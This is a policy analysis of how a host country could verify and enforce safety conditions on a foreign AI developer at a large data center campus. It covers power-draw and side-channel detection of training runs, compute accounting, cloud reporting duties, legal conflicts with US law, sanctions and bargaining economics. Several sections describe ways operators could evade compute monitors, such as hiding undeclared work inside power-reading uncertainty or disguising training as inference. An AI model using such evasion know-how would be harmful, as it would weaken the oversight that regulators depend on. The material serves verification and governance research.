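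The license is the most useful comparison for the campus. If the host's testers saw only the finished version of a model trained elsewhere, they could measure how it behaves but might not learn how it came to behave that way. They also could not read its weights as a programmer reads source code. But a finished model's weights stay the same until the developer updates them, so testers can at least examine one version thoroughly.

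### American supercomputers under watch

Cold War supercomputer sales are the closest precedent in subject, since governments wanted to control what customers did with powerful machines. The US government feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles, or to break codes. But the positions were reversed, because the exporting country set the conditions and the host country had to accept them.

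In the late 1980s, the United States let India buy a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer for weather forecasting in New Delhi, with safeguards against other uses. India had wanted a more powerful model for a scientific institute in Bangalore. In some supercomputer sales, the seller's engineers also served as resident monitors. They were already on site to maintain the machine and knew it well enough to notice unusual work.

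After the Cold War, the US Export Administration Regulations still listed safeguards that officials could require for high-performance computers. These included round-the-clock supervision, control over who could use the machine, and daily checks of usage logs, which the site had to keep for at least a year. Security staff could examine programs before they ran, stop a job in progress, and inspect its results. Monitoring in practice may have been less thorough than the regulations allowed.

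The supercomputer was easier to inspect than an app or a phone network because it was a single machine in one building. Its permitted use was also fairly distinct from the forbidden one. A weather center runs a known set of forecasting programs on a regular schedule, so a monitor could question a long job that was not part of that set. A determined customer could still have disguised a weapons calculation as research.

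Usage checks would be less informative at an AI campus, because the developer has permission to train and run large models there, and the same kind of work can produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. Resident monitors might see from a log that a training run was large enough to trigger the specimen condition, but not whether the model can help build a biological weapon. They could therefore tell the institute when to test a model, but the tests would still be needed.

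The United States could make credible threats because few other countries made supercomputers, and customers needed parts and service from the manufacturer. That advantage faded as buyers found alternatives. India, for example, set up its own supercomputing center in 1988, partly in response to the export restrictions, and presented a machine called PARAM in 1991. A host state has even less control over supply. It can withhold land, power or permission, but the developer brings the scarce chips and the models.

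### How the four tests apply to the campus

The table applies the four tests to each arrangement and to a foreign developer at the 300 MW campus.

| Arrangement | Fixed object | Qualified inspectors | Independence | Threat to end the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mitigation agreements | Good for data, networks and access to buildings | Agency staff, auditors and monitors | The government approves key people, but the company usually pays | Strong: a new review can lead to a forced sale |
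| Huawei center | Partial: inspectors could seldom match code to installed software | Strong: about 40 vetted specialists | Huawei paid, while the state directed the work | Weak while networks depended on the equipment |
| TikTok joint venture | Poor: code and recommendations keep changing | Oracle has the skills; outside researchers have no assured access | Weak: Oracle is also an owner | Strong in law, but the president chose not to enforce it |
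| Supercomputer sales | Good: one machine with an approved purpose | The seller's engineers knew the machine | Independent of the customer, but not of the seller | Strong while customers had few other suppliers |
| Developer at the campus | Good for site security; partial for models | Depends on whether the host can recruit a specialist team | Depends on who appoints and pays the inspectors | Limited mainly to the site |

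The campus does worst on the last test. In both US investment cases, the inspecting country was also a very large market. T-Mobile's business was in the United States, and TikTok had more than 200 million users there. Either company would have put that business at risk by rejecting the government's terms. The developer at the campus would lose only a place to run its chips. A mid-sized host should therefore not expect to get the terms Washington gets just by copying the text of a CFIUS agreement.

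Britain's position was closer to that of a mid-sized host. To keep its British customers, Huawei paid for an inspection center, handed over source code, and accepted the publication of embarrassing findings for years. This suggests that a country with moderate bargaining power can obtain detailed access. Getting Huawei to change how it develops its products was much harder, even though British phone companies were paying customers. A host that wants a developer to delay or alter a model would be asking for that harder concession, with only a site to offer in return.

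## What a host government can see and enforce inside the site

Officials can learn a good deal about the 300 MW campus without going inside, because a site that large needs a high-voltage connection and rows of cooling equipment, which are hard to hide. The information that matters most for AI safety is inside, held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. The table starts with what is visible from outside the fence and ends with the developer's own test results.

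| Signal | What it shows | Who holds it | Can the host compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | The size of the site and roughly how busy it is | Network company and operator | Yes, though a fast meter would need a license term |
| Buildings and cooling | Stage of construction and maximum load | Planning authority; anyone with satellite images | The host already has most of it |
| Chip deliveries | Type and number of chips | Customs, importer and chip owner | Yes at the border; later counts need a right of inspection |
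| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and when | Operator and telecoms companies | Volumes, with a statute; encryption usually hides the contents |
| Operator records | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | Hyperscaler or other cloud provider | Yes with a statute, unless foreign law conflicts |
| Workload data | Code, training data and logs | Tenant | Only from the tenant or with its help |
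| Model weights | The model itself | Developer | Only through a license or contract that binds the developer |
| Test results | What the model can do | Developer and outside evaluators | As for weights; the records may be abroad |

Chip deliveries are the most useful signal visible from outside the site, because the type and number of chips limit what the site can compute. But customs officers see the chips only once, and servers can later move to another building. A host that wants a current count therefore needs a register of serial numbers and the right to check it against the servers in the data halls.

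Traffic volumes hint at how a cluster is used. A cluster that serves customers exchanges data with the outside world all day, while a training cluster sends most of its data between its own chips. To learn more, inspectors would have to look at that internal traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the work the company has declared. Some versions could fit existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware, and nobody has yet shown that such a device works.

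To learn about weights and test results, the host depends on the testing access it has secured by license or contract, because meters and customs records cannot provide that information.

### From megawatts to FLOP

An official who knows a site's power supply can estimate how much computing the site could do. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and each accelerator, or AI chip, uses 1.4 kW, including its share of servers and cooling. The site can then run about 71,000 accelerators. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, together they perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the specimen condition.

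Those chip figures are rather old. OpenAI's Abilene site uses about 2 kW per chip, by the earlier estimate. Newer chips use more power but calculate faster. The last row of the table assumes 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, two and a half times the older rate, to show how much the difference matters.

| Power and speed per chip | Chips at 100 MW | 90 days at 100 MW | 90 days at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
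| 1.4 kW, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2 kW, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2 kW, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 50,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

With the fast chips, the 300 MW campus could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days instead of 19. An official who knows the campus's power but not its chip type could misjudge that time by a factor of two or three.

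These totals measure capacity. A site that could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days might use that capacity to train one frontier model, train 20 smaller ones, or answer customers' questions. Its chips might be idle part of the time. If the developer did half of a larger training run in Texas, nothing at the campus would reveal the run's full size.

Even a perfect power meter cannot show how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). A chip's power draw is the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead such as idle power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. The operator controls all three, and the meter records only total power.

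Suppose the operator declares a certain amount of work. The most undeclared work that could fit within the same energy reading is:

*(uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ energy per undeclared operation*

The undeclared work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations used 0.51. By their formula, the worst case comes when the declared work fills about 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The meter could then miss undeclared work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in 16-bit format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit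 ones.

That is an upper limit, and perhaps no real schedule could reach it. But in runs matched for total energy, the researchers hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity. The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, reruns the declared work and can predict what kind of work an operator would hide. No deployable method exists for determining the clock speed. The measurements come from single chips of a model that Nvidia introduced in 2020, so the exact numbers would differ at a modern campus.

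### What cloud companies know about their customers

The company that rents out the chips knows much more than the meter shows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they require banks to identify customers and airlines to check passengers. Cloud companies would secure their machines, keep records of use, verify what customers tell them and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

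Cloud companies already hold billing data and basic technical information about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer has used and to tell whether the work was large-scale training or inference. To learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data. More research might let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data, through "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it.

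Estimating compute can be simple. If a tenant at the campus books 60,000 chips for 50 days, and each chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the booking could support a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. The cloud company could ask whether the tenant plans to train a covered model, and check for an access certificate before the work starts. A booking for 6,000 chips over the same period would not trigger the question.

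The United States began to build such a system in 2023. Executive Order 14110 directed the government to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. It also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to identify and report on American customers too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a host should not assume that American cloud companies still collect this information for Washington.

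A host could write similar duties into its own operating license, but it must place them on the right company. A landlord that supplies halls, power and cooling to a developer with its own chips has a record of electricity use but not of chip-hours. If a developer runs its own cloud, there may be no separate customer to identify. Heim and colleagues say the duties should cover internal use too, so that a company can't escape them by calling the work its own.

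An operator's customer records cover only its own machines. A developer can move work elsewhere or describe it inaccurately, and a customer that resells capacity may hide who is using it. The host therefore still needs the developer to declare its total training compute, and can check the part used on the campus against the operator's records.

### Recognizing a training run from outside

Researchers have tried to check such declarations with sensors that the operator does not control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained 17 open models, ran them, and did 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on the recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even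 for models it had not been trained on.

A chip's power draw reveals training because training has a step that inference lacks. After processing a batch of data, the chip updates the model's parameters, and its power draw briefly falls in a recognizable way. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise with software that had seen only the other three. The software caught at least 99 percent of the samples for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent.

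Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but needed no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the chip's supply current while it was idle or running permitted inference, then set a monitor to raise an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

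That result is impressive for one chip, but on a campus with 150,000 chips, each with its own monitor and the same error rate, inspectors would receive about 17,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip, whereas frontier training connects many thousands.

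The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all of the chip's later idle time, so inspectors would soon have noticed the mistake. But if an operator ran training during the recording, the monitor might raise no alarm at all during later hidden training. Inspectors can catch some bad recordings, but not all, by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor reacts.

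Attaching a probe to every chip would be expensive, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. A meter on the main supply would be far simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested that idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a lighter phase in which they exchange results, so the site's total power rises and falls at the same rate. A meter that takes at least two readings a second could detect this rhythm, but an ordinary billing meter, which records consumption every half hour or so, could not.

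In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a single meter checked every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day. They cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per day by combining a whole day's readings, and still caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small training test, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

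Nobody has shown that the detector works at a real data center. All the power data came from a model, not from measurements at a real site. Other machinery with a regular cycle could trigger the detector, and so could some kinds of permitted inference. Equipment that smooths a site's demand, which an operator might install to protect the grid, could hide the rhythm the detector looks for unless the meter sits between that equipment and the chips.

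Such a meter is more useful to the host if the license permits only inference, because a detected training run is then evidence of a breach. If the license permits training, as in the specimen condition, the meter mostly confirms what the developer has already declared. It cannot show which model the developer is training or what that model can do.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector could instead ask the operator to account for its use of all its chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The data center keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, partly by rerunning some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

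At the 300 MW campus, 150,000 chips would provide 324 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The operator would therefore have to account for at least 79 percent of all chip-hours before inspectors could rule out an undeclared run of that size. If the chips were two and a half times as fast, the operator would have to account for more than 91 percent.

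Power readings alone are too imprecise for this. Kimpson and colleagues hid the use of 41 percent of a chip's capacity, about twice the 21 percent that the slower chips would leave unexplained. The comparison is rough, because their hidden work used 8-bit operations, which they consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. Still, inspectors would need the operator's records and would have to rerun samples of the work to check that the records are accurate.

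Staff are another source of information, and the host can start using it right away. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to verify how companies use large numbers of AI chips: features built into the chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. They conclude that operators could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems, while the methods involving people need little preparation. The campus's technicians live in the host country, and its laws could protect them if they report a breach. But they may know little about the models, since the researchers who train the models usually work elsewhere.

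### Monitoring as a security risk

Chip companies could build monitoring into the chips, so that each chip records its work or checks that it has permission to run. This could give inspectors the clearest view, but it also draws the strongest criticism. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a chip able to examine its own computations for a government would contain a "government-mandated security vulnerability". At worst, the government could watch everything anyone computes on the chip.

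Ball gives the example of American phone companies, which US law requires to make wiretapping possible for the police. Hackers linked to China used the wiretapping systems to get into the companies' networks. He also expects monitored chips to push some AI work into an underground market and to encourage rival countries to build their own chips.

Supporters of compute governance accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power among the risks. They would limit controls to industrial-scale computing, use privacy-preserving technology, review the controls regularly and add legal safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when the same device both monitors and controls a chip. They also suggest thoroughly vetting network devices and sensors and limiting what these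 can do.

These safeguards are most convincing for external sensors, since a passive meter cannot shut down a chip or alter its work. But sensor data can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, so millions of detailed readings of electrical current would be worth stealing. The host could reduce this risk by recording less often, and might lose little by doing so, since the researchers' software worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold. A slow meter on the main supply should reveal far less about any one model.

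Monitoring inside chips is mostly theoretical for a mid-sized host, which does not design the chips and could hardly persuade a foreign manufacturer to make a special version for one campus. The host can set standards for the building and network, and Ball does not object to that. He calls exchanging easier permits for strict data center cybersecurity "eminently achievable".

### Whose orders the operator follows

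The host must get any information it cannot measure itself from a company, and that company often answers to another government as well. The best evidence of how often is Richardson and colleagues' data on 775 data center projects outside the United States. They began by asking an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, and found projects in 123. Researchers then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. The projects represent about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

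American companies accounted for 48 percent of the investment but only 18 percent of the projects, because they tend to run larger ones. Excluding investment with no known operator, their share of investment was about 75 percent. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They take an estimate that 54 percent is in the United States and add 48 percent of the remainder. The 76 percent figure is much weaker than the others because the 54 percent comes from a count of very large cloud data centers, and the 48 percent assumes that money invested is a good measure of computing power. They also say they probably missed many projects in China, where American operators are less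 common, so the true share may be lower.

The site's operator will probably be American and will have to obey both the host government and the US government. The host can search the building, fine the local subsidiary and prosecute its staff. The US government can do the same to the parent company, where the senior executives and most of the business are. An operator that must disobey one government has more to lose by disobeying the US, so the host should try to write conditions that don't conflict with US requirements.

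### Where US law could conflict with the host's demands

The two governments could come into conflict because both want the same data. The United States and China each have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order a cloud company to produce data it controls on a server at the campus, and a court can forbid the company to tell anyone. The host might have promised the developer that nobody outside the institute would see its files, but it could not guarantee that the hyperscaler would withhold them.

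US law can also forbid disclosures that the host government requires. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American cloud companies from giving foreign governments the contents of customers' communications. The CLOUD Act lets the US government make exceptions by agreement, and Britain and Australia both have such agreements, but they cover investigations of serious crime, so a routine safety inspection would not qualify. It is unclear how far the ban extends to files such as training logs or model weights, and a cautious cloud company might refuse to hand them over until a court decides.

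The host can avoid much of this problem by structuring its requests carefully. The ban covers contents, so the hyperscaler should be freer to report customers' names and chip-hours. Customers can also consent to disclosure, so the access agreement could include the developer's consent for the hyperscaler to give the institute specified logs. For anything more sensitive, the institute should ask the developer directly, since the developer can release its own records without relying on the hyperscaler.

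Careful drafting would not resolve every conflict. For example, the host might order a hyperscaler to suspend an American developer while Washington wanted the service to continue. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle competing claims over data centers through diplomacy. A host would do better to agree on a procedure with Washington before the campus opens than during a dispute.

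### Penalties at a working data center

A sanction should pressure the company that broke the rule while sparing the other customers. This is harder at a data center than at a factory because many companies may depend on the same building. For example, a hospital that stores its records there has no influence over a developer that refuses a safety test.

| Sanction | Breach it suits | Effect on other customers |
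|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Late reports or missing records | Almost none |
| Suspension of one developer's covered models | Refused testing or unrepaired security faults | Small, unless they use those models |
| Limit on one tenant's chips | A breach where a full stop would harm the tenant's users | Small |
| Power limit for the whole site | Operator refuses to act against a dangerous tenant | Severe |
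| No permission to expand | Repeated breaches by the operator | None now, but future customers wait longer |
| Closure of the site | Grave danger that nothing else can stop | Very severe |

Fines are the easiest penalty to adjust. A fine that grows every day gives a developer a reason to send a missing report now instead of next month. But a developer with no local assets may not pay, so the host should take a deposit in advance or make paying the fine a condition of keeping the access certificate.

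Suspension can cost a developer more than many fines. If a developer rents 50,000 chips at an illustrative price of $2 an hour each, a 14-day suspension wastes about $34 million of rented time, and it may delay a product worth much more. The operator can suspend the developer by closing its accounts, without interrupting other tenants' machines. But suspension also affects other companies if they have built their services on the developer's model. In that case, the institute could stop new training at once and give users of the existing service a few days to switch, unless the danger is immediate.

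Power limits are a poor way to punish a tenant, although they have the advantage that the network company can apply them from outside the site. Suppose the government cuts the campus from 300 MW to 225 MW because of a breach by the developer with 50,000 chips. At 2 kW per chip, the operator has to switch off 37,500 of its 150,000 chips. If it spreads the cut evenly, two-thirds of the loss falls on customers who did nothing wrong. It could also switch off only those customers' chips and leave the developer's training run untouched.

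A limit on the developer's chips would be fairer. If the operator cut the developer's allocation from 50,000 chips to 25,000, a training run would take at least twice as long, but the developer could keep serving its customers with the remaining chips. The host would again depend on the operator to apply the limit and keep records to prove it. The site-wide power cut should therefore be a backup in case the operator refuses to act.

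The evidence also limits how severe a sanction can be. The sensor technology is so untested that no court should let a government suspend a $30 billion campus's main tenant because of an alarm. An alarm can justify a question, a request for logs or a visit. Baker and colleagues note that rules can treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as itself a violation. The host would then only have to show that the company withheld records it had agreed to provide, not that a secret training run took place.

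Refusing permission to expand works slowly, but it doesn't harm existing customers or require anyone to switch off a machine. It suits an operator that keeps missing deadlines or repeatedly admits developers without certificates. The law must make license compliance a relevant ground for the decision, since ordinary planning law would not. The threat also works only while the company still wants more data halls, and a developer that rents space may not care whether its landlord gets them.

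## Whether conditions survive competition between host countries

The penalties at the 300 MW campus matter only to a company that has chosen to be there. Before it builds, a company can compare the host's terms with other countries' and take its chips elsewhere. Whether it accepts a safety condition depends on how much better the site is than the best alternative, how much the condition costs, and how much the company has already spent.

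### The bargain before construction

Let V(host) be what the project is worth to the company at the host's site, after every cost except that of the condition. V(next) is what the same project is worth at the next best site, which is the company's outside option. If the condition costs c over the life of the project, the company accepts it when:

*c ≤ V(host) − V(next)*

Suppose the campus is worth $30 billion to the company in the host country and 3.5 percent less at the next best site. The company would then accept any condition that costs it less than the $1.05 billion difference. If the two sites were worth the same, a condition costing $1 million would be enough to make it choose the other site.

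The cost c to a developer includes staff, audits, possible delays, and the risk that testers leak the developer's secrets. It also includes the precedent, since other hosts may ask for whatever the developer gives the first one.

Officials rarely know how much a company's next-best host country is worth to it, and the company has a reason to exaggerate. They can at least ask whether the company has land, permits and a scheduled date for a power connection there. Without these, that alternative may be years away.

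The inequality also assumes that the company will build at only one of the two sites. A company with more chips than powered sites would want both, and its alternative to the host's site might be a third, worse one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote an interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described that situation, saying that Microsoft's biggest problem was a shortage of power, not a glut of computing. If chips are scarce instead, every chip the company sends to the host is one it can't use elsewhere, which weakens the host's bargaining position.

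### What makes one site worth more than another

The best public evidence on the gap between sites is the Carnegie financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It projects the finances of a 100 MW data center with current Nvidia chips over twelve years in each of ten countries, then adds an estimate of the business's value afterwards. The inputs include equipment, construction, electricity, staff, taxes, building time and the rental price of chips. The model discounts future income at 6 percent a year after inflation.

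The researchers then changed one input at a time for an American site. The last column scales their results to 300 MW.

| Change | Value lost at 100 MW | Value lost at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | $1.3 billion |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | $1.0 billion |
| Opening three months late | $178 million | $530 million |
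| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million | $520 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million | $180 million |

Delay is expensive because a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Electricity, by contrast, costs less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's main assumptions.

The United Arab Emirates came first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany came last. The order is sensitive to delays. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A host that can shorten its own approvals therefore has something valuable to offer, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such governments to have considerable freedom in the deals they negotiate.

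The researchers call their results tentative, and much of the data needed to confirm them is private. Their model assumes that a data center earns the same in every country, but renting some chips cost 23 percent more in South Korea than elsewhere. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, which is more than the Emirates' entire lead, so a developer with many customers near the campus may accept a slower site. They also did not model safety conditions, so any comparison with the cost of testing has to come from outside their work.

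Power also matters in other studies, but regulation plays a larger role. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, associate clusters of AI data centers with renewable energy, developed power and fiber networks, cool climates and stable policy. They describe Microsoft and Oracle as choosing sites for regulation and tax incentives, and Google and Meta as choosing them for renewable power and good connections. These results are suggestive at best, because they used language models to extract the motives from company reports, policy documents and news coverage, and companies do not always publish their real reasons for choosing a site.

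### After the money is spent

Once the company has built the campus, leaving means abandoning part of its investment. Let K be what it has sunk into the site, at current value, and s the share it could recover by moving or selling the assets. The company now tolerates a more expensive condition:

*c ≤ V(host) − V(next) + (1 − s)K*

Raymond Vernon called this shift the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a mine has to offer a foreign company good terms, because the company can dig elsewhere. Once the company has dug the shaft and built the railway, it can't take them home, so the government can demand more. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe the company's assets as turning into hostages, with new demands ranging from higher taxes to seizure. Eden and Molot add that governments tend to see less benefit in a foreign company the longer it stays.

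The theory explains mining better than manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power mattered, but it did not shift steadily towards the host country as it had in natural resources. Where technology kept changing and companies were globally integrated, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's power could grow.

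AI data centers have both of those features, and most of their value is in equipment that a truck can carry. Suppose equipment costs $40 billion per gigawatt and makes up 80 percent of spending, in line with Bank of America's estimate. The 300 MW campus would then need $12 billion of equipment and $3 billion of buildings, cooling and power systems. Suppose also that the company could recover 75 percent of the price of new chips but only 10 percent of the rest. The table shows how the company's position changes, with the gap between the sites held at $1.05 billion.

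| Stage | Value sunk into the site | Lost by leaving | Most expensive condition the company tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nothing | Nothing | $1.05 billion |
| Halls finished, no chips | $3 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Chips newly installed | $15 billion | $5.7 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Chips due for replacement | About $3 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.75 billion |

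If the company could move none of the equipment, it would lose nearly $15 billion by leaving just after installation. Being able to move the chips cuts that loss by more than half. The chips' short life also limits how long the host keeps its advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that companies replace chips every four years, and each time the company can send the new ones to another country.

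A company that leaves a host country can sell the data halls and grid connection it leaves behind. Legal 500 calls power and connections the main drivers of a British data center's value. But the buyer's tenants would face the same safety condition, so the buyer would pay less for the site if the condition were expensive to meet.

These figures apply to whoever owns the chips and buildings. A developer that rents has sunk little beyond its lease and the work of setting up its systems, so its K is small even when the owner's is enormous. After construction, the host may gain a great deal of power over the operator but very little over the developer whose models it wants to test. This is a good reason to settle the testing terms before the developer signs its lease.

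### Why expansion restrains both sides

In this example, a host that raised its demands the day after the chips arrived could impose another $2 billion of costs without driving the owner out. But the owner would probably build the next phase of the campus elsewhere, and other investors would ask for either a higher return to cover the risk or written promises against later changes.

The company has a similar reason to keep its word. If a second 300 MW phase were also worth $1.05 billion more in the host country than elsewhere, the company would be foolish to risk it to save a few million dollars on audits. This incentive depends on the host being willing to refuse the expansion, and a government that has already announced the new jobs may not be.

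This mutual restraint is strongest while both sides expect more building. It weakens once the company decides the next phase will be the last, or once the local grid has no spare power. A condition that relies on this restraint should include a schedule of reviews from the start, because a company that knows in 2027 about a 2031 review can factor it into its costs.

### What a condition costs at one gigawatt

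A 1 GW campus running at full load uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so a difference of $10 per MWh in the price of electricity changes its annual bill by $87.6 million. A compliance program that costs $20 million a year adds the equivalent of about $2.30 per MWh.

The $20 million figure is illustrative. It would pay for 60 specialists at $250,000 each and leave $5 million for outside audits. If the site averaged only 70 percent of its full power, the program would cost about $3.30 per MWh.

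Delay is far more expensive than the compliance program. If the company writes off $40 billion of equipment evenly over five years, the equipment loses $8 billion of value a year. A 30-day delay would therefore cost about $660 million, as much as 33 years of the compliance program.

Two of these assumptions can be checked. The assumed five years is within the three to six years that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for replacing chips and servers. The assumed $40 billion is close to what the Loughton project in Essex implies. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* gives the project's price as $2.7 billion for an initial 50 MW. That is $54 billion per gigawatt, and 80 percent of it is about $43 billion. This estimate would be lower if the price also covered the site's planned growth to 90 MW.

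As a separate check, the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts the cost of a three-month delay at $178 million for 100 MW, which scales to about $590 million a month for 1 GW. The two estimates are close even though the Carnegie model measures lost value over the whole project, while the other measures the write-off of equipment.

| Burden at a 1 GW campus | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
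| Compliance program that delays nothing | $20 million a year |
| Electricity that costs $10 more per MWh | $88 million a year |
| A third of the equipment idle for 30 days | $220 million |
| All the equipment idle for 30 days | $660 million |
| Opening one year late | $5.4 billion |

Incident reports, customer records, certificate checks and routine audits therefore cost companies little. Model testing also costs little if the institute works while the developer is still finishing the model and the chips keep running other jobs. It becomes expensive if the host holds up the whole campus until testing ends. A slow approval with a fixed date is better than one with no deadline, because the company can plan its chip deliveries around the date.

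Whether security conditions survive competition between host countries could depend on what they require. Guards, locks and inspections at the site are a small part of a campus budget. But if the host demands a level of protection that the developer doesn't meet anywhere, the developer may have to rebuild systems across the company.

Fixed costs weigh more on smaller sites. A program costing $20 million a year adds about $7.60 per MWh at the 300 MW campus and $46 at a 50 MW site. Over the Carnegie model's twelve years, with its allowance for later value, the program would cost about $250 million before tax. The 300 MW campus would lose roughly as much by opening six weeks late, so a host that can approve it six weeks sooner would offset the program's cost. The host should probably ask for less from a 50 MW site.

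However, the developer would leave, or never come, if the host demanded that it delay or alter a worldwide release. If a model would earn $20 billion a year, a month's delay would postpone about $1.7 billion of sales, which is more than the $1.05 billion gap between the sites.

Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that most host countries have much power of that kind. He compares them with oil states and notes that a major oil power controlled around 5 percent of world production in the 2010s. In his 2025 estimates, the Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI compute in the best case, while the EU's planned large data centers and France's own projects might together reach 2 percent. Most other countries' plans were far smaller. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share could give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines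 off.

Leicht's argument is strong against a host that hopes to influence how the whole industry develops its models. It is weaker against a host that places a light condition on one campus, because the host only needs a site whose advantage over the alternative outweighs the burden of the condition.

### Two British projects that lost their customers

Britain has recently lost two prominent AI customers, at least for now, and neither case involved safety testing. Microsoft was to be the main tenant at Loughton, where Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips. The local council granted planning permission in mid-2026, after the investment minister wrote to urge approval, but The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had ended its contract.

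Microsoft probably withdrew because the wait for grid power could have lasted into the 2030s, whereas Nscale had planned to finish the site early next year. But IBTimes UK points out that neither company has publicly tied the withdrawal to the wait. Microsoft said only that its decision "relates to a single site", according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*.

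Microsoft still works with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Windows Central's *Microsoft is no longer involved in a planned UK AI data center* reports that Microsoft accounts for more than 40 percent of Nscale's $103 billion in contracted revenue, and that Loughton was believed to be a small part of it. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. As expected from the bargaining argument, Microsoft, the tenant, could leave much more easily than Nscale, whose project is tied to the land.

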